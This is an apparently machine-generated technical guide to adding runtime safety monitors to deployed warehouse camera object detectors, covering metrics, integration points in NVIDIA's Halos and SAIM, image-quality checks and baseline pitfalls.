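# Adding Runtime Monitors to Deployed Vision Models Without Retraining: Methods and Limits

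## What it means to add a monitor to a deployed vision model

Runtime monitoring of a vision model means running a second program, the *monitor*, alongside a deployed model, the *base model*. The monitor can warn when the base model's input or output should not be trusted. The base model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay unchanged. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on laser-ranging (lidar) detectors, uses the terms introspection and integrity monitoring for the same practice. A monitor attaches warnings to some of the base model's answers, and a person or machine then has to act on those warnings. It does not make the base model more accurate.

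### A camera above a forklift aisle

For example, a fixed camera might film a warehouse aisle that people and forklifts share. Each frame goes to an object detector, the base model in this example, which looks for people and forklifts. If a person comes too close to a forklift, the system slows or stops the forklift. NVIDIA's *Deploy AI Perception* describes a product of this kind, in which "proximity events" support automatic slow-down or stop when people and equipment come within unsafe distance.

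For each frame, the detector produces a list of detections. Each detection has a rectangle around the object (the bounding box), a class label such as "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The operator sets a confidence threshold, and the system drops every detection that scores below it. If the threshold is 0.5 and a worker half hidden by a pallet scores 0.42, the rule that stops the truck never receives that detection. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would keep it, but would probably also let through a few false detections, such as coats on hooks labeled "person".

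It is not safe to treat the confidence score as the chance that the detection is right. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained networks to read handwritten digits and then gave them 10,000 pictures of clothing. The networks classified about 4,000 of the pictures as digits with a score of 0.95 or more.

*Ground truth* is the correct answer for a frame, usually boxes drawn by hand. Evaluators usually compare a detected box with a ground-truth box by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1, and shifting one sideways by half its width lowers the score to a third. Most evaluations count two boxes as a match if they score at least 0.5. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical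 Machine Learning*, required 0.7 for a detector that finds runways in images taken during landing.

A person whose ground-truth box matches no detection is a *missed object*. A detection that matches no ground-truth box, or has the wrong class, is a *false detection*. A detection whose box is far too large or too small causes both errors, because it matches no ground-truth box and leaves the person unmatched.

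In live operation, there are no human-drawn boxes to check the model's detections against. If the model misses the worker behind the pallet, it returns an empty list of detections, just as it would for an empty aisle. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a monitor can only find such errors indirectly, by comparing the output with another sensor, known physics, earlier frames or the network's internal workings.

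### Why the base model stays as it is

Operators often can't retrain a deployed model because the vendor owns it and doesn't provide access to its weights or training images. Certification is another obstacle. NVIDIA promotes it to warehouse operators as assurance that a deployment has passed evaluation, but that assurance covers the model the inspectors examined, not a retrained version. Where retraining is possible, it still costs money for new images, labels and tests, and the retrained detector will also make errors.

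There is also an engineering argument for keeping the monitor separate from the model. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes models that learn to predict their own failures from monitors outside the model. When a model learns its task and its rejection rule together, changing the rule means retraining the whole model, which is a poor fit for the common practice of building on ready-made models. A separate safety team can develop an outside monitor later. An outside monitor may still read the model's internal signals. Dario and colleagues call this gray-box monitoring, in which the monitor may observe any input, state or output of the model but may not modify the model.

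The monitor itself can still need training. Even one that only watches the video, such as NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)*, needs a learning period for each camera, and a new one when the mounting or the scene changes. Other monitors need far more. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) froze a person detector and trained a monitor network of about 2.6 million parameters to predict when the detector would miss someone. They used 64,115 labelled images, with a tenth held back for tuning. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) also left their detector unchanged and trained its monitor on 52 versions each of 7,836 labelled photographs, a total of more than 400,000 images.

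So a buyer who sees "no retraining" on a product sheet still has to ask whether the monitor needs a *calibration set* (labelled examples for setting its threshold or fitting its scores), who will label it, and whether the images must come from the buyer's own aisle. Updates to the vision model also matter. Becker and colleagues' monitor learns the behaviour of one detector, so if the vendor replaces that detector, the operator's monitor is fitted to a model that is no longer running.

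### Three levels of access

What a monitor can compute depends first on the data it can read. Ferreira and colleagues group outside monitors mainly by whether they read the model's inputs, its internal representations or its outputs. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) uses the same grouping. For a buyer, this grouping translates into three levels of access, each including the one before.

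| Access | What the monitor sees | What it needs from the vendor | What it might notice in the aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream-only | The video | Nothing, if the operator can copy the camera stream | Dust on the lens |
| Output | Also the boxes, classes and confidence scores | A feed of detections, ideally including those below the threshold | A worker who vanishes for three frames and returns |
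| Internal | Also values from the network's intermediate layers | A model file or interface that exposes those values, and notice of every update | Layer values unlike those behind earlier correct detections |

Stream-only monitors are the easiest to install because they are independent of the base model, but this independence also limits them. Ferreira and colleagues point out that two networks trained on the same data can fail on different images, and that the video alone is not enough to predict which images this detector will fail on. Internal signals carry more information about the model, but researchers have found no general rule for which layer to read, and results vary across datasets.

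A monitor with more access to the model does not always catch more errors. Dario and colleagues compared a stream-only monitor, which checks four simple image properties such as brightness, with an internal monitor, which checks values from the layer just before the output. The runway detector made errors on about 20 percent of ordinary test images, and each monitor caught errors on about 4 percent of all images. The internal monitor needlessly rejected 6.6 percent of images, compared with 15 percent for the stream-only monitor.

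Under heavy image noise, the detector failed on 82 percent of images. The internal monitor caught failures amounting to less than 5 percent of all images. The stream-only monitor caught every failure, but only by rejecting every image, including those the detector had handled correctly. That may be the right response when a camera's sensor is failing, but it involves no judgement about individual detections.

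### Scoring the detector and scoring the monitor

Papers in this field score two different things, the base model and the monitor, and they use some of the same words for both.

The detector's *recall* is the share of objects present that it reports. If 100 people cross the aisle and it reports 78, its recall is 0.78. Its *precision* is the share of its detections that are right. If it made 90 detections to find those 78 people, its precision is 0.87. These values are realistic; the runway detector of Dario and colleagues had a recall of 0.781 and a precision of 0.869.

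Precision and recall both change with the confidence threshold, so researchers often prefer a measure that covers all thresholds. As the threshold falls, precision and recall trace a curve, and the area under it is the average precision for one class. *Mean average precision* (mAP) is the mean of these values over all classes, so a detector with an average precision of 0.80 for people and 0.60 for forklifts has an mAP of 0.70. If the two values were swapped, the mAP would still be 0.70, although the detector would be much worse at finding people. The best detector on COCO, a public collection of labelled everyday photographs, had an mAP of about 0.63 when Ferreira and colleagues wrote their survey.

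A monitor can make two kinds of error. A *monitor miss* is a base model error that the monitor does not flag, and a *false alarm* is a warning when the base model was right. Recall and precision also apply to the monitor. Suppose the base model gets 20 of 1,000 frames wrong, and the monitor flags 19 of those and 49 frames that the model got right. The monitor's recall is 0.95 and its precision is 0.28, so nearly three in four warnings are false.

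Most monitors compute a suspicion score for each frame and warn when it passes a threshold. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates this score without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen frame that the model gets wrong scores higher than a randomly chosen frame that it gets right. An AUROC of 0.90 means the monitor ranks such a pair correctly 90% of the time, and 0.50 is chance level.

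The *false-alarm rate at 95% detection* is the share of good frames that the monitor flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 percent of wrong frames. If it flags 270 of 900 good frames, the rate is 30 percent. Some papers instead hold false alarms at 5 percent and report the share of errors the monitor catches, as in one of the measures that Ferreira and colleagues list. Results reported under the two conventions are not directly comparable.

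### Four questions that a monitor may answer

A warning that reads "camera 7: problem" could mean at least four things. First, the video may be faulty because the stream has frozen or a pallet is blocking the lens. Second, the image may be intact but unusual compared with a chosen reference set, which makes it an *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input. If the images as a whole have changed from those the vendor used to build or test the model, this is called *distribution shift*. Third, the model may have made a particular prediction that is likely to be wrong. Fourth, the detector may have become less accurate under current conditions, and a monitor can try to estimate its accuracy without labels. Becker and colleagues similarly distinguish between whether the input is different, whether the predictions are reliable, and how the detector is performing now.

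Answering one of these questions does not answer the next. For example, if the staff in a cold store put on thick winter coats, a detector trained on summer clothing may struggle even though the video is flawless.

People often assume, without noticing, that an unusual input will produce a wrong output. When Dario and colleagues added dense artificial fog to their runway images, the detector made errors on 29 percent of them, but the stream-only monitor rejected about 95 percent. The monitor rejected two thirds of all the images even though the detector had processed them correctly.

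An OOD monitor can also fail to raise an alarm when the detector misses a person in an ordinary image, which is worse for the worker behind the pallet. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted three established OOD methods to predict when their detector would miss a person in ordinary photographs. The methods' AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.54, close to chance, while a monitor trained on labelled misses reached 0.93. The comparison somewhat favoured the trained monitor, since the OOD methods had seen no examples of failure. But the near-chance scores still make sense, because people get missed when they are small or partly hidden, and a photograph with a small person in it is not unusual. On cartoons, tattoos, bad weather and other departures from ordinary photographs, the best of the three methods rose to 0.69, so unusualness is some guide to error when the images really are strange.

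Counting warnings about single predictions does not give the detector's accuracy. If a monitor flags 60 frames in 1,000, the detector may have failed on 20 or on 200, depending on how many warnings are false and how many errors the monitor missed. An accuracy estimate, such as a recall of about 0.78 this hour, cannot be used to identify which person a forklift's detector failed to see. Knowing the type of disturbance is also not enough to determine how much harm it does. Becker and colleagues found that knowing whether two disturbances belong to the same family, such as blur or noise, was only a weak guide to whether the detector responded to them in similar ways (AUROC about 0.55).

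Monitors that check different things can be useful in combination. Dario and colleagues ran three in sequence on their ordinary test images. Two were the monitors described above, and the third checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted approach. Together they caught about half of the faulty images, more than twice as many as any one alone. But they also needlessly rejected 31 percent of all images, which the researchers consider too high for safety-critical use.

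### Where the field comes from

Engineers used safety monitors on machines well before neural networks became the dominant method for perception. A classic monitor checks a simple rule on a measured quantity, such as whether a robot can brake within the distance its laser measures to the nearest obstacle. Pixels offer no such quantity, so computer vision researchers had to find substitutes. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, trace the idea to "evaluator algorithms" from before the deep-learning boom, which learned from past failures to judge whether a program had located a human body's pose correctly. A later system, ALERT, predicted a vision system's failure from general features of the image alone. Researchers then began monitoring activity inside the network. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron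 Activation Patterns*, ran the training data through a trained network again, stored the patterns of active neurons, and checked whether the pattern behind each new decision resembled a stored one.

By the time of the 2023 tutorial, the machine learning and formal methods communities were building similar monitors but drawing the line between normal and abnormal in different ways. In their 2024 survey, Ferreira and colleagues argued that researchers too often tested whether monitors could spot unusual data rather than whether they could spot the model's mistakes.

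The broadest source on current practice is *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), which reviews 136 studies of all kinds of machine learning, 100 from the academic literature and 36 from "gray" sources such as company blogs, tool documentation and preprints. Publications rose from 2019 onwards. Changes in the input data made up 26 percent of what the gray sources monitored, compared with 18 percent in the academic ones. Nearly half of the studies used methods that need no ground truth, which is useful in, for example, a warehouse where nobody labels frames. Naveed and colleagues caution that methods that compare data distributions without labels may detect shifts that don't affect the model's performance.

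## Connecting a monitor to cameras and model outputs

An engineer adding a monitor to the camera above the forklift aisle first has to decide where to connect it. Each frame passes through several programs before the system can stop a forklift, and a monitor can read different data at each step.

### The path of one frame

The camera compresses its images, usually as H.264 or H.265 video. Other machines fetch the video using the Real-Time Streaming Protocol (RTSP). The receiving program requests a description of the stream, sets up a connection and sends a play command. The video travels separately from these commands, in small packets, so it can fail while the control connection keeps working. NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* lists this fault in its simulated cameras, where the packets stop arriving, sometimes after hours of normal operation.

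A decoder turns the packets back into full pictures. In a typical sequence documented by the chipmaker Qualcomm, one component then converts each picture into the size and form the model requires, another runs the model, and a third turns the model's raw numbers into detections.

The detections then go out as a message. Intel's *Scene Controller Data Formats* requires each message to include the camera's identifier, the time the camera acquired the frame, and the detected objects grouped by category. A sample message in Intel's *POI MQTT Pipeline Design* lists a person with a bounding box in pixels and a confidence of 0.91. An application reads these messages and applies rules such as stopping a robot when a person comes within a metre.

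A monitor can tap this path at six points.

| Tap point | What the monitor reads | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Camera stream | Compressed video, which it decodes itself | Whether the base model received the same frame, and what it detected |
| Decoder output | The full-size picture | The effect of resizing, and the detections |
| Model input | The resized picture | Detail lost in resizing, and the detections |
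| Inside the model | Values from intermediate layers | The original picture, and any later filtering of detections |
| Detection message | Boxes, classes, scores and a timestamp | The picture, and objects the model missed or scored below the threshold |
| Application event | For example, "person crossed the line" | Everything that happened without triggering an event |

The camera stream, detection messages and application events usually cross a network, where an operator can copy them without modifying the vendor's software. The decoded picture, resized picture and layer values normally stay inside the vendor's program.

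Application events are the easiest data to read, but they leave out a lot. NVIDIA's *Integration Guide* describes an application that switches off a forklift's safety function while the forklift works inside a trailer, as long as nobody else is inside. The application counts people as they cross a virtual line at the trailer's edge. If the detector misses a worker for the second or so that the crossing takes, the count stays at zero while the worker is inside. A separate rule for a restricted zone at the gate might still catch the worker. But a monitor that reads only events has nothing to check, because the missed crossing produced no event.

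### Reading the same camera twice

NVIDIA's Safety AI Monitor (SAIM) opens the same camera streams as the perception software and decodes them itself, so it still has video if the perception software crashes. However, it checks its own copy, which may differ from the images the base model received.

Many cameras offer both a detailed main stream and a smaller substream. *ONVIF Generic Events*, a configuration guide for surveillance software, sets up a blur alarm on the main stream of such a camera. If the detector reads the substream, the alarm is checking different images from the ones the detector receives. Even when the monitor and the detector read the same stream, the detector usually works on a smaller copy of each frame. A worker who is 90 pixels tall in a 1920 × 1080 frame is only 30 pixels tall after the frame is reduced to 640 × 360. A sharpness check on the full-size frame can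 therefore pass even though the detector receives very little detail.

The two programs may also process different frames, since a detector that can't keep up will skip some. This hardly matters for detecting a fogged lens, which affects thousands of frames in a row, but it matters a lot for a monitor that judges single predictions. If the frames are half a second apart, a forklift moving at 2 metres per second will have travelled a metre between them, and the monitor will compare the detector's box with an image that shows the forklift in a different place.

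To pair a prediction with its frame, the monitor needs a timestamp or frame number that both programs share. The acquisition time in Intel's format works for this. The time when a program received the frame is less useful because network and decoding delays vary.

Clocks on separate machines can also disagree. SAIM is part of a larger NVIDIA product, Halos, in which a program called the Safety Event Integrator combines reports from several cameras. According to NVIDIA's *SEI Configuration*, the integrator by default marks any event more than one second old as stale, and NVIDIA instructs developers of its proximity application to skip stale events. If the perception machine's clock is two seconds behind, all of its events look stale on arrival. Mistakenly entering zero as the time limit can have a similar effect, because the integrator logs a warning and falls back to 5 milliseconds, which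 few events are likely to meet.

Much smaller offsets affect how the integrator merges two cameras' reports of the same event. It scores their similarity in time, place and attributes such as object type, with default weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and merges them if the weighted total reaches 0.4. Similarity in time falls off along a bell curve with a width of 10 milliseconds. Two reports one frame apart at 30 frames per second (33 milliseconds) therefore score almost nothing for time and merge only if place and attributes supply the whole 0.4. For slightly unsynchronised cameras, NVIDIA suggests widening the curve to as much as 25 milliseconds, which would raise the same pair's time score to about 0.4 out of 1 before weighting.

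Reading a stream twice also means decoding it twice. NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* describes a mode without SAIM for machines without spare graphics or decoding capacity. NVIDIA also leaves SAIM out by default when it tests Halos on the target hardware, where the monitor would add load to a computer already running perception. Each extra reader normally receives its own copy of the video over the network. To reduce the load on the cameras, Halos uses a relay server, which NVIDIA's *Glossary* describes as taking in the camera feeds and streaming them to other programs.

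A second program reading a camera stream can break the stream for the first. NVIDIA's simulated cameras return an error if two or more programs request the stream's description just after start-up. NVIDIA attributes this to the simulator, and physical cameras may not have the problem. An installer can easily test a camera by opening its stream a second time while watching the detector's output.

A camera's stream can be healthy even when the base model isn't receiving it. NVIDIA describes another fault in which the perception software keeps a camera's old identifier after someone registers the camera again. The software then receives no frames from that camera. The camera's current stream may still play normally, so a monitor reading it would find nothing wrong.

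### Rebuilding the engine to reach internal values

Some monitoring methods need values from intermediate layers, and these are often hard to get. Before deployment, a vendor usually compiles the trained network into an *inference engine*, a program optimised for a particular chip. The compiler merges neighbouring layers and keeps only the required outputs, so an intermediate value may never reach memory that another program can read. To export that value, an engineer must declare the layer as an extra output and recompile the network, normally from the original model file.

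The rebuilt engine uses the same weights, but it may run more slowly, and its detections may differ slightly because the chip performs the arithmetic in a different order. An operator who chose to add a monitor to avoid changing a certified model would need to ask whether the certificate covers the rebuilt engine.

### The message contract in Halos

The Halos Outside-In Safety Blueprint is NVIDIA's reference design for controlling robots and forklifts with fixed cameras. Version 1.3 is an early-access release, and NVIDIA warns in its *Release Notes* against using the release's unfinished features in production. The documentation is dated 8 August 2026 (NVIDIA, *Index*, 2026).

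Halos separates the perception software from the *Safety Core*, which contains SAIM, the integrator and a program that decides what the machine should do. NVIDIA supplies a perception system but allows any other that meets three requirements. The system must send its messages through Kafka, a widely used message broker where programs publish messages under named topics. It must use two topics, one for alerts about zones and virtual lines and one for frame-by-frame analysis such as distances. It must encode the messages in NVIDIA's schema so that both sides use the same fields.

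This arrangement is convenient for a retrofit because the vendor of the base model doesn't have to expose the model's internals, and the operator can replace the detector without rewriting the Safety Core. But the contract covers the form of the messages, so a wrong detection can still satisfy it.

The contract also requires the class names in the safety rules to match the detector's labels. An ingestion program compares each message with a list of these rules, such as "a person is less than 1 metre from this robot", and turns matches into safety events. If a new detector version labels people "worker" instead of "Person", the rule for people no longer matches anything.

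Faults in this link are easy to overlook because the ingestion program silently drops messages it can't parse. A schema change can therefore produce no events, just as a quiet aisle does. If the ingestion program stops, the integrator takes about 250 seconds at the default setting to declare it dead. NVIDIA's guide is inconsistent about whether a broken Kafka connection generates a software-failure event. It lists persistent loss of the connection as a cause, but elsewhere states that receive errors do not generate one. An installer would do well to test this by stopping the broker during commissioning.

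### One file that links streams to names

Halos lists its cameras in a short text file. Each line has a pipeline number from 1 to 8, a sensor name such as "Camera_South", and the RTSP address of that camera's stream. The file can hold at most eight cameras, and the Safety Core will not start if two lines share a number or a name.

SAIM uses the addresses to open the streams. The ingestion program uses the names to identify each event's camera, so the perception software must publish the names exactly as they appear in the file. NVIDIA's *Deploy the Safety Core* stresses this requirement. The integrator then checks the number and the name, and drops events that don't match. It also drops events whose pipeline number exceeds a separate limit, which NVIDIA sets to three by default. If an operator adds a fourth camera to the file without raising this limit, SAIM will monitor the camera, but the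 integrator will drop its events before they reach a decision.

When the camera names and pipeline numbers match, a warning about a camera reaches that camera's predictions. For example, if the lens of Camera_South fogs over, SAIM reports the camera as invalid, and the integrator stores that status under pipeline 2. When the perception software next reports a person from Camera_South, the ingestion program looks up the camera's name and attaches the number 2 to the event. The integrator then finds the stored status and marks the event as unhealthy. NVIDIA instructs developers to discard such events.

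### When several cameras become one sensor

The 3D version of the perception software breaks this link by merging the views from several cameras into a single bird's-eye view of the floor, from which it can measure distances. NVIDIA's proximity example, still a preview, uses this version to slow a humanoid robot when a person is between 1 and 2 metres away and stop it when the person is closer than 1 metre. The example runs on a synthetic dataset with four cameras.

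Every event from the merged view carries the name of the group ("bev-sensor-1" in the shipped configuration), not the name of a physical camera. SAIM needs a line in the file for each physical camera so it can open each stream, while the ingestion program needs the file to contain the group name used in the events. NVIDIA tells operators to list the physical cameras and leave the group out.

The ingestion program therefore cannot find "bev-sensor-1", logs a warning about an unknown sensor and gives the event pipeline number 0. The integrator lets events with that number through without checking the name. But it stores SAIM's verdicts by pipeline number, and no camera has the number 0, so a verdict about a single camera never applies to a merged event.

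Suppose one of the four lenses fogs over and the merged view places a worker 2.3 metres from the robot when the true distance is 0.9 metres. SAIM correctly reports the camera as invalid, but the event is not flagged as unreliable when it arrives, and the robot receives the command for normal operation.

The system still enters its safe state if SAIM classifies all the safety-relevant cameras as invalid, but three of the four could fail without triggering this. NVIDIA also points to its Perception Container Monitor, which checks the perception software as a whole and so covers merged events too. However, that monitor is a preview in version 1.3, and NVIDIA has not validated its behaviour for safety use. NVIDIA permits merged events to bypass the integrator's merging step, but this does not restore the missing camera names.

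NVIDIA tells operators of 3D systems to expect the unknown-sensor warnings. In a 2D system, the same warning would suggest a misspelt camera name, and the events would presumably also lose their link to SAIM's verdicts. Staff who have learned to ignore the warning in a 3D system may ignore it in a 2D system too.

A correct warning can thus fail to reach the prediction it concerns. This can happen wherever software combines data, because one output then depends on many frames and perhaps on several cameras. It can also happen when the warning comes late. NVIDIA has SAIM report a fault only after it has lasted for a while, to avoid reacting to brief glitches, so events based on the first bad frames are treated as healthy.

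One remedy would be to have each merged event list the cameras that contributed to it, so that the integrator could mark the event if any of them was invalid. But then a single fogged lens might cause most of the events in the building to be marked. Removing the bad camera before merging would be better, but the perception software would have to accept verdicts from the monitor, which requires the vendor's help. Whatever the design, an installer can cover one lens and check whether the resulting events carry a warning when they reach the decision program.

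### Baselines after a redeployment or update

SAIM compares each camera's images with a *baseline*, the stored statistics of its normal picture, and saves the baseline in a file named after the sensor. When an operator redeploys the perception software or reboots the machine, the relay server issues new stream identifiers. If the operator has used those identifiers as sensor names, SAIM exits at start-up because no baseline files match the new names, even though the old files are still on the disk.

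That failure is at least visible. NVIDIA also ships default baselines for cameras named "Camera_01", "Camera_02" and "Camera", which it tuned to its own reference loading dock. If an operator uses one of these names and the learned baseline goes missing, SAIM loads the default and starts normally, using another site's statistics. Operators can avoid both problems by choosing lasting, distinctive names, updating the stream addresses after each redeployment and confirming that SAIM has loaded the right files. NVIDIA also advises repeating the learning pass, which takes five minutes in its example.

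A baseline can also go out of date while its name still matches. A firmware update may change how a camera sharpens its pictures, suppresses noise or sets exposure. SAIM would still load the old baseline and might then keep raising false alarms. It might also miss a dirty lens, which is harder to spot than a false alarm. If the new firmware sharpens every picture, the lens may have to get dirtier before the sharpness falls out of range. NVIDIA's instructions on when to relearn a baseline don't mention firmware.

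A monitor that reads only the camera stream keeps a valid baseline when the base model is updated, but it can't detect the update. A monitor fitted to the old model's confidence scores or layer values can misjudge the new model. If the new version gives higher scores to everything, a monitor that uses those scores may rate the model as healthier even if it makes more mistakes. An update may be a single line in a changelog. Halos 1.3, for instance, moved its reference perception software from release 3.2.0 to 3.2.1.

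A version number is weak evidence of which software is running. NVIDIA warns that its package installer skips a rebuilt package whose version number hasn't changed, leaving the old program in place. It is safer to store a checksum of the model file with each baseline, along with the camera's firmware version and stream settings, and to relearn the baseline when any of them changes.

If the vendor hosts the model and shares no file, the operator can run the same recorded frames through it every week and compare the detections with those from the first run. This needs no labels, and a difference larger than rounding error means something in the pipeline has changed. Someone still has to label some frames to find out whether the new version is better or worse.

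## Checking the camera and the image

A monitor that reads only the video can check whether the detector had a usable picture. This check is useful because a detector behind a fogged lens keeps producing lists of detections that look normal.

### Broken streams and bad pictures

Some faults appear before there is any picture to judge. If a camera loses power, the monitor's connection drops and its attempts to reconnect fail. Lost packets do subtler damage. H.264 video spreads large pieces of a picture over several packets, and most pictures record only what changed since an earlier one. A single missing packet can therefore smear part of the image until the next complete picture arrives. According to an earlier version of NVIDIA's documentation, SAIM reports a camera as invalid after a set number of failed connection attempts, or when the number of dropped fragments passes a threshold.

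A frozen picture is harder to detect because, if the camera keeps resending its last good frame, the packets still arrive on time and the picture stays sharp. NVIDIA doesn't list frozen pictures among the faults that SAIM detects. Comparing successive frames is a simple test, since sensor noise makes live frames differ slightly, but compression can erase those differences when nothing in the aisle moves.

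A monitor can compute simple measures of a decoded image, such as brightness, contrast and sharpness. Brightness is the average pixel value, usually on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and contrast is how widely the values spread around that average. A common measure of sharpness is the average difference between neighbouring pixels. These differences are large along the edges of shelves and floor markings, and they shrink when the lens loses focus. Fog lowers contrast and sharpness, while a failed lamp mostly lowers brightness.

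These values mean little without information about the scene, because a well-focused camera facing a blank wall also scores low on sharpness. The camera maker Axis sells a comparable program, AXIS Image Health Analytics, which marks such scenes as unsuitable. In these scenes, it can still report that the image is too dark, but not that the view is blocked, blurred or redirected.

### How SAIM reaches a verdict

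SAIM accounts for differences between scenes by keeping a baseline for each camera. An installer first runs it in learning mode, which monitors all the cameras for a fixed time and produces no verdicts. According to NVIDIA, SAIM records each camera's usual brightness, contrast, sharpness, level of detail and colour in this mode.

In active mode, SAIM loads the baselines and scores every decoded frame against the baseline for its camera. The verdict is either SENSOR_VALID or SENSOR_INVALID. SAIM changes it only when a condition persists, but NVIDIA doesn't state for how long. SAIM logs a cause code for each verdict. The main causes are as follows.

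| Cause | Verdict | What staff might check |
|---|---|---|
| The frame-quality score stays below its healthy range | Invalid | Lens, focus, lighting, obstructions |
| The stream is lost or reconnecting | Invalid | Power and network |
| Dropped packets have corrupted the video | Invalid | Network load |
| SAIM cannot analyse the video because of an internal failure | Invalid | The monitoring computer |
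| SAIM has just started (SAIM_INIT) | Invalid | Nothing, unless it persists |
| A sustained run of frames has passed the checks (SAIM_SENSOR_HEALTHY) | Valid | Nothing |

The first cause includes fog, a parked pallet, lost focus and exposure faults. These all produce the same code, so someone has to look at the image before deciding whether to wipe the lens or replace a lamp.

SAIM first reports every camera as invalid, before processing any frames, and reports a camera as valid only after a sustained run of good frames. A camera that was already broken at start-up therefore never counts as healthy by default. SAIM also repeats each camera's current verdict every 30 seconds so that the receiving program can recover the verdicts after a restart.

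If SAIM repeatedly fails to analyse a camera's frames, it stops processing that camera, leaves it marked invalid and continues processing the others. NVIDIA instructs operators to fix the cause and then restart SAIM, which repeats the start-up sequence for every camera.

### An illustrative calculation

NVIDIA publishes no formula for the frame-quality score, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the monitor has learned that a camera's sharpness has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 8. Fog forms on the lens and sharpness falls to 70. The distance from normal, in standard deviations, is

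(70 − 120) / 8 = −6.25

If the monitor's limit is three deviations below the mean, it flags every frame with a sharpness under 96 as abnormal. The foggy frame is far below that limit.

The persistence rule matters because a camera produces so many frames. If sharpness followed a bell curve, about one healthy frame in 740 would fall below 96 by chance, or roughly 2,900 frames a day at 25 frames per second. Requiring the low score to last two seconds, or 50 frames in a row, would remove nearly all of these false alarms if the low frames were scattered. The rule also delays each alarm by two seconds, during which a forklift moving at 2 metres per second travels 4 metres.

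Suppose the lens is clean, but the detector misses a worker crouching beside a pallet. The frame's sharpness is 118, a quarter of a standard deviation below the mean. The monitor correctly scores the frame as normal because nothing is wrong with the image.

Small smudges are also hard to detect. If a smudge wipes out all detail in 2 percent of the frame, average sharpness falls only to about 117.6. But that 2 percent could be the far end of the aisle, where people look smallest. NVIDIA lists partial blockage among the faults SAIM detects, but doesn't state how much of the lens an object must cover before SAIM detects it. *SoilingNet* (2019), a paper on dirty car cameras, recommends locating the dirt within the image, since perception software may still work in the clean parts. For a camera above an aisle, this would also show whether the dirt blocks the view of a place where people walk.

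### Five minutes of normal

The 300-second learning pass in NVIDIA's example is also SAIM's default. At 25 frames per second, it yields 7,500 frames for estimating a mean and a standard deviation, but each frame is almost a copy of the one before, and all of them show the aisle under the same lighting. The example's standard deviation of 8 would therefore describe only the variation within those five minutes, which is probably much smaller than the variation over a day or a year.

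Suppose half the lamps go off at night and average sharpness drops to 85. That is 4.4 deviations below the daytime mean, so the monitor would mark a healthy camera as invalid every night. A longer learning pass can't fully solve this. NVIDIA's *launch_hoisa.sh*, the manual page for the program that starts SAIM, gives an upper limit of 3,600 seconds for the pass, and an hour can't cover both midday and midnight.

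Even a 24-hour pass would cause trouble if the monitor pooled day and night frames into one mean and one standard deviation. With equal numbers of each, the example's mean becomes 102.5 and its standard deviation about 19. The limit falls to about 45, which would stop the nightly false alarms but also let the foggy frame, at 70, pass as normal.

Separate baselines for day and night would avoid this. SAIM reads its baselines from a folder named at launch, so an operator could keep a folder for each and restart SAIM with the night folder at dusk. But each restart would briefly mark every camera invalid, which could put the system into its safe state. Seasonal changes cause the same problem more slowly, for instance when low winter sun shines through an open dock door.

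SAIM's default baselines are a worse starting point than baselines learned in a short pass at the site, and NVIDIA warns that the defaults can produce inaccurate verdicts outside its reference loading dock. Yet the manual start command in NVIDIA's deployment guide runs SAIM with these defaults, and the instructions for learning site-specific baselines are in a later note.

A fault present during learning becomes part of the baseline, so if the lens is dusty on installation day, the dusty picture counts as normal. SAIM rejects baselines with unusable statistics, but NVIDIA says these typically result from too few frames, and a steady view through a dusty lens still provides plenty of frames. The installer should clean and focus every camera before the learning pass, and keep a picture from that pass for later comparison.

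Some monitors keep updating their baseline, the view they treat as normal, instead of fixing it at installation. Axis's program relearns a scene in 10 seconds, but it also adopts a new baseline if something blocks or redirects the view for more than 10 minutes, as a pallet left in front of the camera over lunch would. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, avoid this by comparing each frame with recent frames that raised no alarm. When they let their detector learn from every frame, it came to treat a lens that stayed covered as normal and stopped raising alarms about it.

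Their method could still miss dust that settles over several weeks. In their main tests, it compares each frame with only the last 12 accepted frames, and dust that builds up this slowly would never make a frame look much worse than those 12. A fixed baseline like SAIM's is better suited to catching slow dust, provided the baseline hasn't gone out of date for other reasons.

### What tests on other detectors found

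NVIDIA previewed its SAIM monitor in release 1.2, with checks for unusual images and blocked cameras, and added more frame-quality checks in release 1.3. It gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate for SAIM, but published results for other detectors show how hard the task is.

Ma and colleagues give the full rules for their detector. It reports a covered lens when the average difference between neighbouring pixels falls below 45 percent of its recent value and brightness has shifted by 20 to 45 levels. The brightness condition is meant to exclude ordinary lighting changes. A separate rule covers abrupt changes of scene. The researchers tested the detector on several kinds of data.

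| Test material | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Short clips with artificial covers | 94% of covers | 4% of unaltered clips, 10% of clips with a sudden lighting change |
| Real photographs from two outdoor cameras | 20–39% of obstructed lenses, 0–28% of blurred images, under 1% of rotated views | 0–0.9% of normal photographs |
| 4.5 million video frames from two cameras, with tampering added by software | 24 of 576 events | 4–5% of normal frames |
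| 9.09 hours of ordinary recordings | No faults present | None |

The 94 percent figure overstates the detector's performance because the researchers generated covers that shifted brightness by 24 to 40 levels, within the range the detector can flag. In the long videos, only 9 of 192 covering events met the detector's conditions, and it detected 6 of those. On one of the two cameras, it flagged a smaller share of tampered frames (2.8 percent) than of normal ones (4.9 percent).

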